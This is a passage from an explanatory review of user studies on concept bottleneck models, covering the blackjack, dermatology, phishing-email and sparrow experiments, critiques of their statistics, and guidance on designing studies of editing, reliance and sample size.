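| Concepts, sliders and saliency maps, never edited | 83.4% | 83.5% |

Furby and colleagues report that seeing the concepts raised accuracy by 6.4 points with the accurate model and 3.3 points with the inaccurate one, a statistically significant effect (p = 0.042).

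They found no significant benefit from editing. Players who edited averaged 84.7%, and everyone else averaged 83.3%. (The paper's table swaps these figures, but only this order is consistent with the overall average of 83.6%.) Comparing editors with players who had no sliders gave a p-value of 0.27, and comparing them with players who had sliders but didn't use them gave 0.195. Players also chose whether to edit, so those who did may have differed from the rest in skill or effort.

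Comparing whole groups avoids that problem. With the accurate model, players who had sliders but no saliency maps must have averaged between 83.8% and 86.6%, regardless of how many of them edited. That is below the 91.0% scored by players who could only look at the concepts. The sliders may have distracted people from good advice, but the gap could also be due to chance because the groups were so small.

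The benefit of seeing concepts is uncertain too. The test was one-tailed, so it could detect only an improvement. A two-tailed test, which also allows for harm, would give a p-value of about 0.084. The paper reports ten p-values across the two studies, and none is below 0.005, the threshold that a simple correction for ten tests would require.

It is also unclear how much the models helped overall. Players made 74.4% of their moves correctly in the unaided game and 83.6% with a model. But each person played their only unaided game first, so some of the nine-point gain may come from practice.

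Ratings of the explanations didn't clearly support editing either. The highest average score, 0.78 out of 1, came from players who saw the accurate model's concepts but couldn't edit them. Players who saw only its suggested move gave 0.74. Players who edited agreed less that the explanations were free of inconsistencies, rating that statement 2.96 out of 5, compared with 3.59 among all players. Editing may have confused them or helped them notice real inconsistencies.

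### Agreement and over-reliance

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often people agreed with the model. Blackjack players agreed with it on 86.7% of the moves where they edited a concept, compared with 77.1% of other moves. This extra agreement did not clearly improve accuracy, so Furby and colleagues warn that editing may lead people to trust a model too much.

The 86.7% figure counts a match with any suggestion the model made before, during or after the edits, so seeing several suggestions gives a person more chances to match one. Of the 60 moves with edits, 46 matched the model's first suggestion, 50 matched its last, and 52 matched at least one. Agreement with the model's current suggestion therefore rose by four moves.

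Even that rise has two possible explanations. The player may have followed the model's new suggestion, which would be over-reliance if the suggestion was wrong. Or the player may have already chosen a move and adjusted the concepts until the model agreed. Researchers would need to record the player's choice before showing the model's suggestion to tell these apart.

Some of the evidence suggests that players trusted the models too little. They agreed with the accurate model only 80.1% of the time, although its label accuracy was 98.9%, so most would have done better by always following it. They agreed with the inaccurate model 74.6% of the time, about 7 points below its label accuracy of 81.3%. The misquoted accuracy of 96.4% would make that gap about 22 points.

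The agreement and accuracy figures are inconsistent. If a model is right 98.9% of the time and a player agrees with it 80.1% of the time, the player can be right at most 81.2% of the time. Yet every group with the accurate model scored above 83%. The paper averages accuracy by player and apparently averages agreement by move, which may explain part of the gap. The model may also have been less accurate on the hands the players were dealt.

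The dermatologists, by contrast, agreed with the model's first label less often on the cases they edited (65.6%) than on those they didn't (81.8%, p = 0.03). Furby and colleagues conclude that editing helped participants match their trust to the model's 70% accuracy. A simpler explanation is that the dermatologists were more likely to edit when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

Furby and colleagues also report that dermatologists' agreement rose by almost 13 points after editing. The rise comes entirely from counting a diagnosis as agreement if it matches any label the model showed. The final diagnosis matched the model's first label in 21 of the 32 edited cases, and it matched the last label in 21 as well. The task has only two possible answers, so anyone whose edits change the label is certain to agree with one of the labels shown.

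### Studies with clinicians since then

A search of arXiv papers from 2025 and 2026 found no other study in which clinicians edited a model's concepts. The search did not cover medical journals, so such a study may exist. Several recent medical papers refer to clinicians when describing their tests but take the corrections from recorded labels.

*NeRD* (2026) reports an experiment on "clinician intervention", but no clinicians took part. Its model writes out its reasoning about a skin lesion before giving a diagnosis. The experiment replaced incorrect statements about concepts with the recorded annotations and had the model diagnose the lesion again. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8%, with an average of 2.26 corrections per case in 73 cases.

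The paper compares this to a workflow in which clinicians review only flagged, high-risk cases. But the test applied edits only to cases where the diagnosis was already known to be wrong and at least one concept was wrong too, which a clinician would not know. Like Shen and colleagues' test on misclassified texts, it left out cases the model got right, so it could not show whether corrections would turn right answers into wrong ones.

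The performance of *TRACE*, the model for assessing brain tumours, depended heavily on which concepts were corrected first. When the oracle corrected the most influential concepts first, performance rose sharply over about five corrections. When it corrected concepts in random order, performance fell below the starting level after more than two corrections. The paper attributes this to related measurements that no longer agreed, such as a tumour's size and its percentage change. A radiologist who corrects errors as she notices them may follow neither order.

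*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) calls its oracle test an "idealized clinician-in-the-loop workflow" because the test assumes advance knowledge of which concepts are wrong. Correcting those concepts raised AUC by 0.139 for lung nodules, but by only 0.034 for calcifications and 0.011 for masses. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The paper leaves to future work a test in which radiologists decide which concepts to review and correct.

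## Randomised studies on phishing emails and sparrows

The largest test of CBMs with users so far is a pair of studies by Bogani and colleagues, with 705 participants in total. In one study, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items with one of four kinds of support:

- no support
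- label only, which showed the model's predicted label
- visible concepts, which also showed the concepts the model had detected
- editable concepts, which had the same display but let people click a concept to change its value and update the label.

Bogani and colleagues assigned people to these groups at random, except for some late recruits to the sparrow study. Comparing the last two groups therefore isolates the effect of being able to edit. Furby and colleagues could not isolate this effect in their study of dermatologists.

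### The tasks and the model's accuracy

Most people have some experience of suspicious emails, but they may disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone". Few people can name a sparrow, but most can see whether its chest is striped. Bogani and colleagues chose the two tasks for this contrast. Each model used six concepts, three for each label:

| Label | Concepts that count towards it |
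|---|---|
| Fraudulent email | Problem alert, time pressure, attachment interaction |
| Legitimate email | Update notification, operational tone, reply request |
| Le Conte's sparrow | Warm-coloured eyebrow, warm-coloured chest, plain sides |
| Savannah sparrow | Crested head, white throat, striped chest |

They kept the lists short to limit mental effort, citing *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which found that explanations become much less useful beyond 32 concepts.

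The emails came from PhishFuzzer, a dataset of real emails and rewritten versions of them (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, 2025). Bogani and colleagues used only emails written by people. They removed the senders' addresses, because a suspicious address can reveal a phishing attempt and let participants ignore the concepts. People can see the address in a real inbox, so the model's support may help them less there.

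For every participant, the model was right on eight of the ten items and wrong on two, one from each class. This fixed its accuracy at 80%, close to the sparrow model's accuracy on its full test set (81.4%) but well below the email model's (92.3%). It also ensured that everyone with support saw some mistakes, which matters because a decision aid is only safe if people can cope with its errors.

The researchers never told participants whether their answers were right, because people who use such systems often can't check a decision straight away and because feedback would have let participants improve from one item to the next. To keep participants trying, they offered £5 bonuses to the five most accurate people in each group.

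### What a click did

Each concept had a value between −1 and 1, and its box was blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if not. Clicking the box replaced the value with the opposite extreme, and clicking again restored the original. This avoided the ambiguous middle values that sliders allow, but prevented users from confirming a concept the model had got right.

The sparrow model's label predictor was very simple. In its training data, each concept had one value for every Le Conte's sparrow and the opposite value for every Savannah sparrow. All six concepts were therefore equally informative, and the fitted weights must be equal in size. Up to a constant factor, the model computed

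score = (crested head + white throat + striped chest) − (warm eyebrow + warm chest + plain sides)

and answered "Savannah" if the score was positive. Suppose the first three values are −0.5, 0.4 and −0.6, and the last three are 0.2, −0.3 and −0.2 (invented figures). The score is −0.7 − (−0.3) = −0.4, so the model answers "Le Conte's". If the user sees stripes and clicks "striped chest", its value becomes 1, the score rises to 1.2 and the answer changes to "Savannah".

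Some concept names did not match what the model had learned. The model learned "crested head" from labels for a brown crown, and "warm-coloured eyebrow" from labels for a buff nape (the back of the neck). Bogani and colleagues renamed these concepts to make them easier to understand, but a user who looked for a crest, as the instructions defined it, was checking a different feature from the one the model had learned. Independent training keeps hidden codes out of the label predictor but does not fix this mismatch, so these edits were less faithful than the training scheme suggests.

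### Team accuracy

| Task | No support | Label only | Visible concepts | Editable concepts | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% | 80% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% | 80% |

In the email study, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none (p = .043 for the label alone, p < .001 for visible concepts and p = .002 for editable ones). In the sparrow study, visible and editable concepts were significantly better than no support (p = .016 and p = .005), but the label alone was not (p = .513). The three supported groups did not differ significantly from one another in either study. These p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons.

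The instructions for the two concept groups defined all six concepts and listed the label each one supported, for example that a striped chest suggests a Savannah sparrow. The other groups in the sparrow study saw only three example photographs of each species. Some of the benefit of visible concepts may therefore come from the instructions rather than the model's output. Testing a group with the same instructions but no model would show how much.

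Visible concepts helped with the emails that the model got wrong. Participants who saw the concepts classified 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = .047). Participants with no support did about as well as those who saw the concepts, so the concepts seem to have prevented the harm of a wrong label but given no further benefit. Editable concepts gave no significant advantage over the label alone on these emails.

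The sparrow study did not repeat this result:

| Model's label | No support | Label only | Visible concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

The three approximate figures are calculated from rounded averages and could be off by four or five points. When the model was right, all three kinds of support helped significantly. When it was wrong, people with no support did best, which suggests over-reliance in the other groups. However, none of these differences was significant (the closest was between no support and visible concepts, at p = .059 or just below). The pool contained only six emails and four birds that the model had misclassified, so one unusually misleading photograph could considerably shift the averages for wrong predictions.

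### What people edited

Participants who could edit concepts made an average of 6.9 edits over ten emails in the phishing study and 9.6 over ten birds in the sparrow study. They were told to correct any concept they disagreed with, even if they accepted the label, but about a third never changed anything.

| Behaviour with editable concepts | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| People who never edited | 31 of 87 (36%) | 30 of 86 (35%) |
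| Wrong concept values that people edited | 22% | 33% |
| Right concept values that people edited | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items with an edit | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items without an edit | 83% | 79% |

People aimed their edits at the model's mistakes (p < .001 in both studies) but left most of those mistakes unchanged. Those who made at least one edit changed about half of the wrong values on sparrows and a third on emails.

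The email figures depend on an uncertain standard for which concept values are wrong. Two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts in the study's items and agreed on 90% of the values for the birds but only 74% for the emails. Some edits that changed a "right" email value may therefore have been reasonable disagreements.

On sparrows, answers were nine points more accurate when people had edited a concept (p < .001). The difference remained when the researchers excluded participants who never edited, so it isn't simply due to differences between people who edit and people who don't. But participants chose which birds to edit concepts for, and someone who can plainly see a striped chest is more likely both to correct the model and to name the bird, whether or not the edit changes the label. On emails, accuracy was about the same with and without an edit (p = .248).

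### Did the ability to edit help?

Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs, "and particularly their interactive component", can make teams more accurate than people working alone or with a label-only system. The randomised comparison gives little support for singling out the interactive component. Teams that could edit the concepts were as accurate on emails as teams that could only see them, and one point more accurate on sparrows, and neither difference was close to significant.

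These results don't rule out a real effect. Based on the reported standard errors, the odds ratio for a right answer with editable versus visible concepts has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.3 on emails and 0.7 to 1.6 on sparrows. For sparrows, the interval includes a benefit or a harm of several percentage points.

The case for editing depends on a second analysis of the sparrow study, which left out the 30 people who never edited. The remaining 56 averaged 86%, significantly better than the label-only group at 79% (p = .049), but not significantly better than the group with visible concepts at 82% (p = .710).

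This analysis removes the less active people from one group but keeps similar people in the others. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) shows that selecting people by what they did after random assignment can bias a result in either direction and by any amount.

The sparrow figures suggest such a bias. The whole group averaged 83% and those who edited averaged 86%, which means those who never edited averaged about 77%. These participants had the same information on screen as the visible-concepts group, which averaged 82%, so they were probably less attentive or less skilled than the typical participant.

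We can roughly allow for this by assuming that the visible-concepts group contained the same share of such people, and that they were also right about 77% of the time. The rest of that group would then have averaged about 84.5%. On this estimate, editing raised accuracy by about 1.5 points, from 84.5% to 86%, for the people who used it.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may explain part of the improvement. They reply that it is unlikely to explain all of it, because removing inactive people from the email study did not produce a comparable gain. Their supplementary tables show a gain there too, measured as the odds of a right answer relative to no support:

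| Task | Everyone with editable concepts | Only those who edited | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1.65 | 2.04 | 24% |
| Sparrows | 1.98 | 2.69 | 36% |

There was also a smaller gain on emails, even though editing an email's concepts was not associated with a better answer. One would expect this if the people who edited were simply more careful. Even if the email study had shown no gain, the reply would be weak, because people who click on concepts may be better than average at judging birds but not emails.

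The paper also attributes the sparrow gain mainly to people resisting the model's mistakes, but the reported accuracies suggest that birds the model got right contributed more. Removing inactive people raised accuracy from 60% to 65% on birds the model got wrong, and from 89% to 91% on those it got right. Because the model got only two of every ten birds wrong, the first increase adds about 1.0 point to the overall average and the second adds about 1.6. The advantage over the label-only group was also significant only for birds the model got right (p = .031).

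### The team and the model alone

Teams with visible or editable concepts were two or three percentage points more accurate than the model, which scored 80%. Bogani and colleagues report no test of this difference. Each group had about 90 people answering ten questions each, so chance alone could produce a difference this large.

A human-AI team that beats both the person and the model would be unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined experiments that mostly used older, non-generative AI. On average, teams did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, found the same pattern with generative AI, with a shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations.

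On emails, the advantage over the model also depends on holding the model's accuracy at 80%. The group with visible concepts was right on about 87% of the emails the model classified correctly and 68% of those it got wrong. If the model had been as accurate as on its full test set (92.3%), this group would have averaged about 85%. The group would probably do better on ordinary emails, because the researchers deliberately included many that people find hard, but it would have to improve by seven points to match the model. On sparrows, the model's usual accuracy is close to 80%, so this problem hardly arises.

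### Confidence and trust

Participants rated their confidence in each answer, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (a guess) to 6. On emails, confidence did not differ between the groups (p = .588). On sparrows, people with editable concepts were more confident than people with no support (medians 4 and 3, p = .025), but not significantly more confident than people who saw only the label or people who could not edit the concepts.

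An eight-statement questionnaire measured trust in the model. The supported groups did not differ significantly on the overall score or on any single statement. Excluding people who never edited revealed a difference on one statement, that the system can do the task better than a novice. People who edited agreed with it less than the label-only group did, with medians of 3.5 versus 4 on emails (p = .007) and 4 versus 5 on sparrows (p = .005).

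Bogani and colleagues suggest that interacting with the concepts may have undermined trust. Alternatively, people who already doubted the model may have been more likely to edit. Either way, the lower ratings did not reflect better judgement, because the model was right 80% of the time, while people with no support were right only 73% to 76% of the time.

An exploratory analysis of the sparrow study gives more direct evidence that editing can help. The researchers tested whether wrong concepts led people to reject the model's answer when it had named the right species. With each additional wrong concept, the odds of a right answer fell by 28% for people who could only view the concepts and rose by 21% for people who could edit them. These trends differed significantly from each other (p = .042), but neither differed significantly from no effect.

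The reason may be that viewers lose trust in a model that misses an obvious striped chest, while editors can correct the chest and see that the label stays the same. But with no wrong concepts, the odds of a right answer were 2.3 times as high for viewers as for editors (p = .058). The estimated ratio falls to about 1.4 with one wrong concept and 0.8 with two, so editors do better only with two wrong concepts, the largest number in the data.

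For the study, the researchers chose photographs that showed all the relevant body parts and checked the concept labels by hand. Ordinary photographs may give users more to correct. Across the model's 59 test images of these two species, its concept predictions matched the species-level labels about 62% of the time, or roughly 2.3 mismatches per bird.

### Who was left out

Bogani and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or left the browser tab more than three times. In the email study this removed 38 of 401 people. In the sparrow study it removed 209 of 551, leaving 342, and the losses were very uneven:

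| Group in the sparrow study | Failed an attention check | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 130 | 85 |
| Label only | 38 | 85 |
| Visible concepts | 19 | 86 |
| Editable concepts | 9 | 86 |

The researchers excluded another 13 people only for leaving the tab. They suspect that people with no support missed the checks because they were not used to reading text on the screen. To avoid very unequal groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400 and assigned the last 151 to whichever groups needed more participants.

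They report that the results did not change when they analysed only the first 400 people. This deals with the non-random assignment but not with the uneven exclusions, which affected those 400 too. In *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (2019), Aronow, Baron and Pinson warn that removing people who fail a check can bias a comparison if their group affects whether they pass, as it clearly did here.

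The people who remained in the no-support group were the minority who had read the screen closely. If they were also better at the task, the study understates how much the model helps, but the direction of the bias is unknown. The comparison between visible and editable concepts is much more reliable, because few people in either group failed a check.

### Three conditions for a benefit

From the two studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that a CBM is most likely to help when users find the task hard, when its concepts are clear and objective, and when users actively engage with it. All three are plausible, but two tasks are too few to tell which of them matters. The sparrow task was both less familiar and based on clearer concepts, so either could explain why its results looked better. People with no support scored 73% on sparrows and 76% on emails, so the sparrow task was only slightly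 harder in practice. The evidence for active engagement comes mostly from the comparison that left out inactive people.

Correct edits could also improve accuracy much more on the sparrow task than on the email task. Given the recorded concepts, the sparrow label predictor identified all 59 test birds correctly, compared with 81.4% from the predicted concepts. On emails, accuracy was about 93% with the recorded concepts and 92.3% with the predicted ones. Even perfect edits would therefore hardly have improved the email model's accuracy across its test set, whether or not users found the concepts clear. An oracle test before the study would have shown this.

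Bogani and colleagues name two further limits. Both tasks had only two possible answers, and tasks with more would usually need longer concept lists, which take more effort to check. The studies also did not systematically vary concept accuracy, so they can't show how many wrong concepts users will tolerate before they stop trusting a correct label.

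## How to design a study of usefulness

In the studies by Bogani and colleagues, being able to edit concepts raised accuracy by at most one point, and the averages don't show why it added so little. A more informative study would measure each step between an edit and a decision, compare groups that differ only in whether they can edit, and recruit enough people to detect a small gain.

### Four steps from an edit to a better decision

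An edit corrects a decision only if the user changes a wrong concept value, the new value is right, the model's label then becomes right, and the user adopts that label. Each step has a success rate, measured among the cases that passed the previous step. Multiplying the four rates gives the share of decisions that editing corrects.

Suppose a model mislabels 100 cases and has one wrong concept value in each. The 33% below is the share of wrong values that people edited in the sparrow study, and the other rates are invented.

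| Step | Rate | Cases remaining | In an oracle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| User edits the wrong concept | 33% | 33 | Fixed at 100% |
| New value is right | 90% | 30 | Fixed at 100% |
| Model's label becomes right | 60% | 18 | Measured |
| User adopts the label | 80% | 14 | Omitted |

The oracle test would produce 60 corrected labels, but the users would make only 14 corrected decisions. The first rate is 100% only if the oracle may correct every concept. When Skirzyński and colleagues capped the number of corrections, the first rate depended on which concepts the program selected. Their fallible simulated expert lowered the second rate, but neither change adds the fourth rate to the test.

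The breakdown also shows what to improve. Making every new value right would raise the total only from 14 to 16, while doubling the share of wrong concepts that people edit would raise it to 29. How often new values are right depends partly on the interface. If a click reverses a yes-or-no value, editing a wrong value always makes it right, but with a slider or a list of colours, people can still choose another wrong value.

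Fourteen corrections in 100 wrong cases is a small gain overall. If the model is right 80% of the time, those 100 cases come with 400 that it labeled correctly, so accuracy rises by at most 14 in 500, or 2.8 percentage points. Some users would have rejected the wrong label without editing, which reduces the gain. Mistaken edits reduce it further. If they affected the decision in 1% of the 400 correctly labeled cases, four right decisions would become wrong. Researchers should therefore count the decisions that editing makes wrong as well as those it corrects, and expect a difference of one to three percentage points.

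### Which groups to compare

Bogani and colleagues' four groups, together with the model's own accuracy, can answer several different questions:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Label only and no support | Does the model's answer help? |
| Visible concepts and label only | Does seeing the concepts help? |
| Editable and visible concepts | Does being able to edit them help? |
| Editable concepts and no support | Does the whole system help? |
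| Editable concepts and the model alone | Is the team better than the model by itself? |

Only the comparison between participants who can edit the concepts and those who can see but not edit them isolates the effect of editing. A gain over the label-only group could come entirely from seeing the concepts.

Editing involves both checking the concepts and seeing how the label responds. To separate their effects, a study could add a fifth group whose members click on any concept they disagree with, but whose clicks don't change the label. If they did as well as people with a working edit function, the benefit would come from careful checking rather than from the model's response to edits.

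Testing the model alone requires no participants, but the model has to classify the same cases as the study's participants. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial of 50 physicians by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access had used little of what the model could do, but without the model-alone score, a reader might conclude that the model had little to offer.

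The opposite problem arises when the model is no better than its users. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a system that presents evidence for and against each answer, and found that people using it did no better than people working alone. About 44% of the unaided participants had outperformed the AI, which may explain the result. A small pilot in which people work without AI support can reveal this problem before the main study.

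### Why edited cases look better

In the sparrow study, accuracy was 88% on birds with an edit and 79% on the rest, but people chose when to edit. The same gap can appear when editing has no effect at all, as in this invented example of 100 judgements:

| How well the person sees the markings | Judgements | With an edit | Accuracy, with or without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 50 | 25 | 91% |
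| Poorly | 50 | 5 | 72% |

Most of the edited judgements come from the first row, so their accuracy is (25 × 91% + 5 × 72%) / 30 = 88%. Accuracy on the other 70 judgements is 79%.

Statistical adjustment removes only part of this problem. Bogani and colleagues adjusted for differences in people's skill and photographs' difficulty, but they could not adjust for what a particular person noticed in a particular photograph.

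### Random access and the effect on people who edit

Researchers can randomize who is able to edit concepts, but they can't make those people edit sensibly. They should therefore compare everyone who could edit the concepts, including those who never did, with everyone who could only view them. This intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of offering the edit function, which a hospital or company needs to know when deciding whether to include it.

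*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians could choose whether to consult a chatbot's suggestions on six written cases. For half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. In an analysis that kept all physicians in their assigned groups, whether or not they consulted the chatbot, the flawed suggestions lowered the average diagnostic score by 14 points.

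A second calculation estimates the effect on people who actually edit. It uses the random assignment as an instrument, meaning something that changes whether people edit but affects their accuracy in no other way:

effect on people who edit = (accuracy with editable concepts − accuracy with visible concepts) / (share of people who edit when they can)

In the sparrow study, the difference was about one point and 65% of people edited, so the estimate is 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5 points. This agrees with the rough allowance for inactive participants in the previous section. This method keeps the two groups comparable, unlike dropping inactive people from one group, but it does not make the data more precise. If a person's answers are only weakly correlated with each other (0.05, as in the next calculation), the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +8 points.

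The estimate depends on these assumptions:

- **Random assignment.** The groups don't differ systematically at the start, and exclusions during the study don't make them differ.
- **No editing in the comparison group.** The interface can guarantee this.
- **No effect without an edit.** The edit function doesn't change the accuracy of people who never use it.
- **No influence between participants.** One person's assignment doesn't affect another's answers.

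The third assumption is the most doubtful, because Bogani and colleagues asked participants to correct the concepts, which could make someone look harder at a bird and then decide that no edit was needed. Also asking the visible-concepts group to check each concept would make the assumption safer.

Applying the formula to each photograph separately would be a mistake, because editing the concepts for one bird may teach a person something that improves her answers on later photographs, even those where she makes no edits. "People who edit" should therefore mean people who edit at least once, and the estimate should cover all their answers.

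### How many people a study needs

Suppose accuracy is 79% in one group and 83% in the other, as it was for sparrows with the label only and with editable concepts. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference (the study's power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

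where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. This gives 7.85 × (0.166 + 0.141) / 0.0016, or about 1,500.

Answers from the same person are correlated, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person gives m answers and the correlation between them is ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgements as it would if all answers were independent. With ten answers per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so each group needs about 2,200 judgements, or about 220 people. With a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 290 people.

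Smaller differences need far larger groups:

| Accuracies compared | Independent judgements per group | People per group, ten answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 79% and 83% | 1,500 | 220 |
| 82% and 85% | 2,400 | 350 |
| 82% and 83% | 22,700 | 3,300 |

The last row matches the sparrow results for visible and editable concepts. Bogani and colleagues had about 86 people in each of these groups. They had calculated that 85 would be enough to detect a different effect, an interaction between the type of support, the true label and whether the model was right. On the assumptions above, groups of 86 had only about a 42% chance of detecting a four-point difference, and about 19% after correcting for six comparisons.

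A non-significant result from groups of this size is therefore weak evidence that editing doesn't help. The confidence interval is more informative. With 86 people per group, it extends more than four points either side of the observed difference, and with 220, just under three. Researchers should decide in advance how large a gain would make an edit function worth adding. If they choose three points, a study that observes no difference can rule out a worthwhile gain with 220 people per group, but not with 86.

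Two changes would reduce the number of people needed. If each person classified 20 items instead of 10, about 150 people per group would be enough to detect the four-point difference. The study could also randomise by case, so that the same person can edit concepts for some items and only view them for others. Differences in skill between people would then largely cancel out, and about 290 people in total could replace two groups of 220. However, what people learn by editing may carry over to the items they can only view, which would make the benefit of editing look smaller. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out a framework for trials that randomise the AI's advice case by case.

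### Following the model when it is wrong

The fourth rate, adoption of the new label, is good only when the label is right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion without enough scrutiny, and it can be severe even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

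*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in pathology. Twenty-eight professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a common genetic test needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgements, participants switched to the AI's side of 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38.

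Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 judgements and report an automation bias rate of 7%. Many of those judgements could not have shown the error, because the AI was right or the person had been wrong to begin with, so the rate among those that could have shown it must be higher. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 may reflect ordinary variation between two estimates of the same image. The AI also reduced the average error of the estimates, so its overall effect looks better when measured by distance from the truth than by the 25% line.

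Half of the judgements had a ten-second countdown. Time pressure did not make these harmful reversals more frequent, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth (28 points on average, compared with 19). People also moved further towards the AI's estimates in general. Rosbach and colleagues measured this with a version of the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

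Someone who changes their estimate from 20% to 30% after seeing an AI estimate of 40% has moved half the distance, which is a weight of 0.5. A study of CBMs could use this measure for numerical labels, such as arthritis severity.

For labels that are simply right or wrong, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found these measures in common use:

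| Measure | Cases it covers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Model wrong | Person follows the model |
| Under-reliance | Model right | Person rejects the model's answer |
| Relative AI reliance | Person wrong at first, model right | Person switches to the right answer |
| Relative self-reliance | Person right at first, model wrong | Person keeps the right answer |

Relative self-reliance uses the denominator missing from the pathology study's 7%. The model may give several labels for one case as the user edits concepts, so researchers should record the label before and after every edit. They can then check for a risk specific to CBMs, that a user makes a mistaken edit, sees the label change to match her own wrong guess, and takes this as independent confirmation.

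A study can apply the same measures to individual concepts by counting how often people change wrong values and keep right ones. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) measured reliance at the intermediate steps of a decision. Showing these steps could help people resist misleading advice, but people who made mistakes at a step sometimes then rejected good advice.

### Why agreement is a poor measure of trust

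Furby and colleagues used agreement to measure trust, but people can behave very differently and still have the same agreement rate. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 two-answer cases and a person agrees with it in 80. She is always right if she rejects exactly the 20 wrong labels, but right only 60% of the time if she accepts all 20 wrong labels and rejects 20 correct ones. People also agree with a model when they have reached the same answer on their own, which requires no trust.

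Questionnaires measure trust more directly, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A single rating at the end also can't show how trust changed after a mistake. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead collects a rating after each problem and compares it with how much the person relies on the system in the next problem.

### Asking for an answer first

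Both relative measures require recording each person's own answer before showing them the model's. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did this. Bogani and colleagues showed the model's label alongside each item, so they can't tell whether a person who gave the model's wrong answer was persuaded by it or would have made the same mistake alone.

For a CBM, the participant would give an answer and a confidence rating, see the model's predicted label and concepts, make any edits, and then give a final answer. The no-support group should also get a chance to revise their first answers, since people sometimes correct themselves without help.

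Asking participants for an answer first may change the behaviour the study is trying to measure, because designers use the same step as a "cognitive forcing function" to make people think before they accept advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that such methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, but also cites a study in which three such methods failed when 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective methods frustrating.

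Asking users to decide before they see the AI's answer does not necessarily improve their decisions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and Chen tested 70 clinicians, whose accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with conventional resources. If the finished product won't ask users for an initial answer, a study could skip that step for a random half of each group and check whether the effect of editing is the same.

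Other cues about reliability can affect the results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw a chatbot's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Half of the physicians also saw accuracy information and a traffic-light rating beside the suggestions, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the others. A study should therefore show the same warnings and accuracy figures to the group that can only see the concepts and the group that can edit them.

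### Predicting the effect of an edit

People who use edits to ask "what if" may learn how the model works without immediately making better decisions. To measure this learning, researchers can show participants new cases at the end of the study and ask whether a given edit would change the label. They can ask the visible-concepts group the same questions to see whether practice with editing helped.

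The percentage of correct predictions can be misleading because most edits don't change the label. In Furby and colleagues' study of dermatologists, only 14 of 93 edits changed it, so someone who always predicted "no change" would have been right 85% of the time. A fairer score is the average of a person's accuracy on edits that change the label and their accuracy on edits that don't, because someone who always gives the same answer then scores 50%.

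The display also limits how well users can predict labels. Bogani and colleagues' interface hid the exact concept values, and they warned in their instructions that the same set of detected concepts could therefore produce different labels. Researchers should calculate the best score possible from the displayed information, so that they don't blame users for errors nobody could have avoided.

### Time

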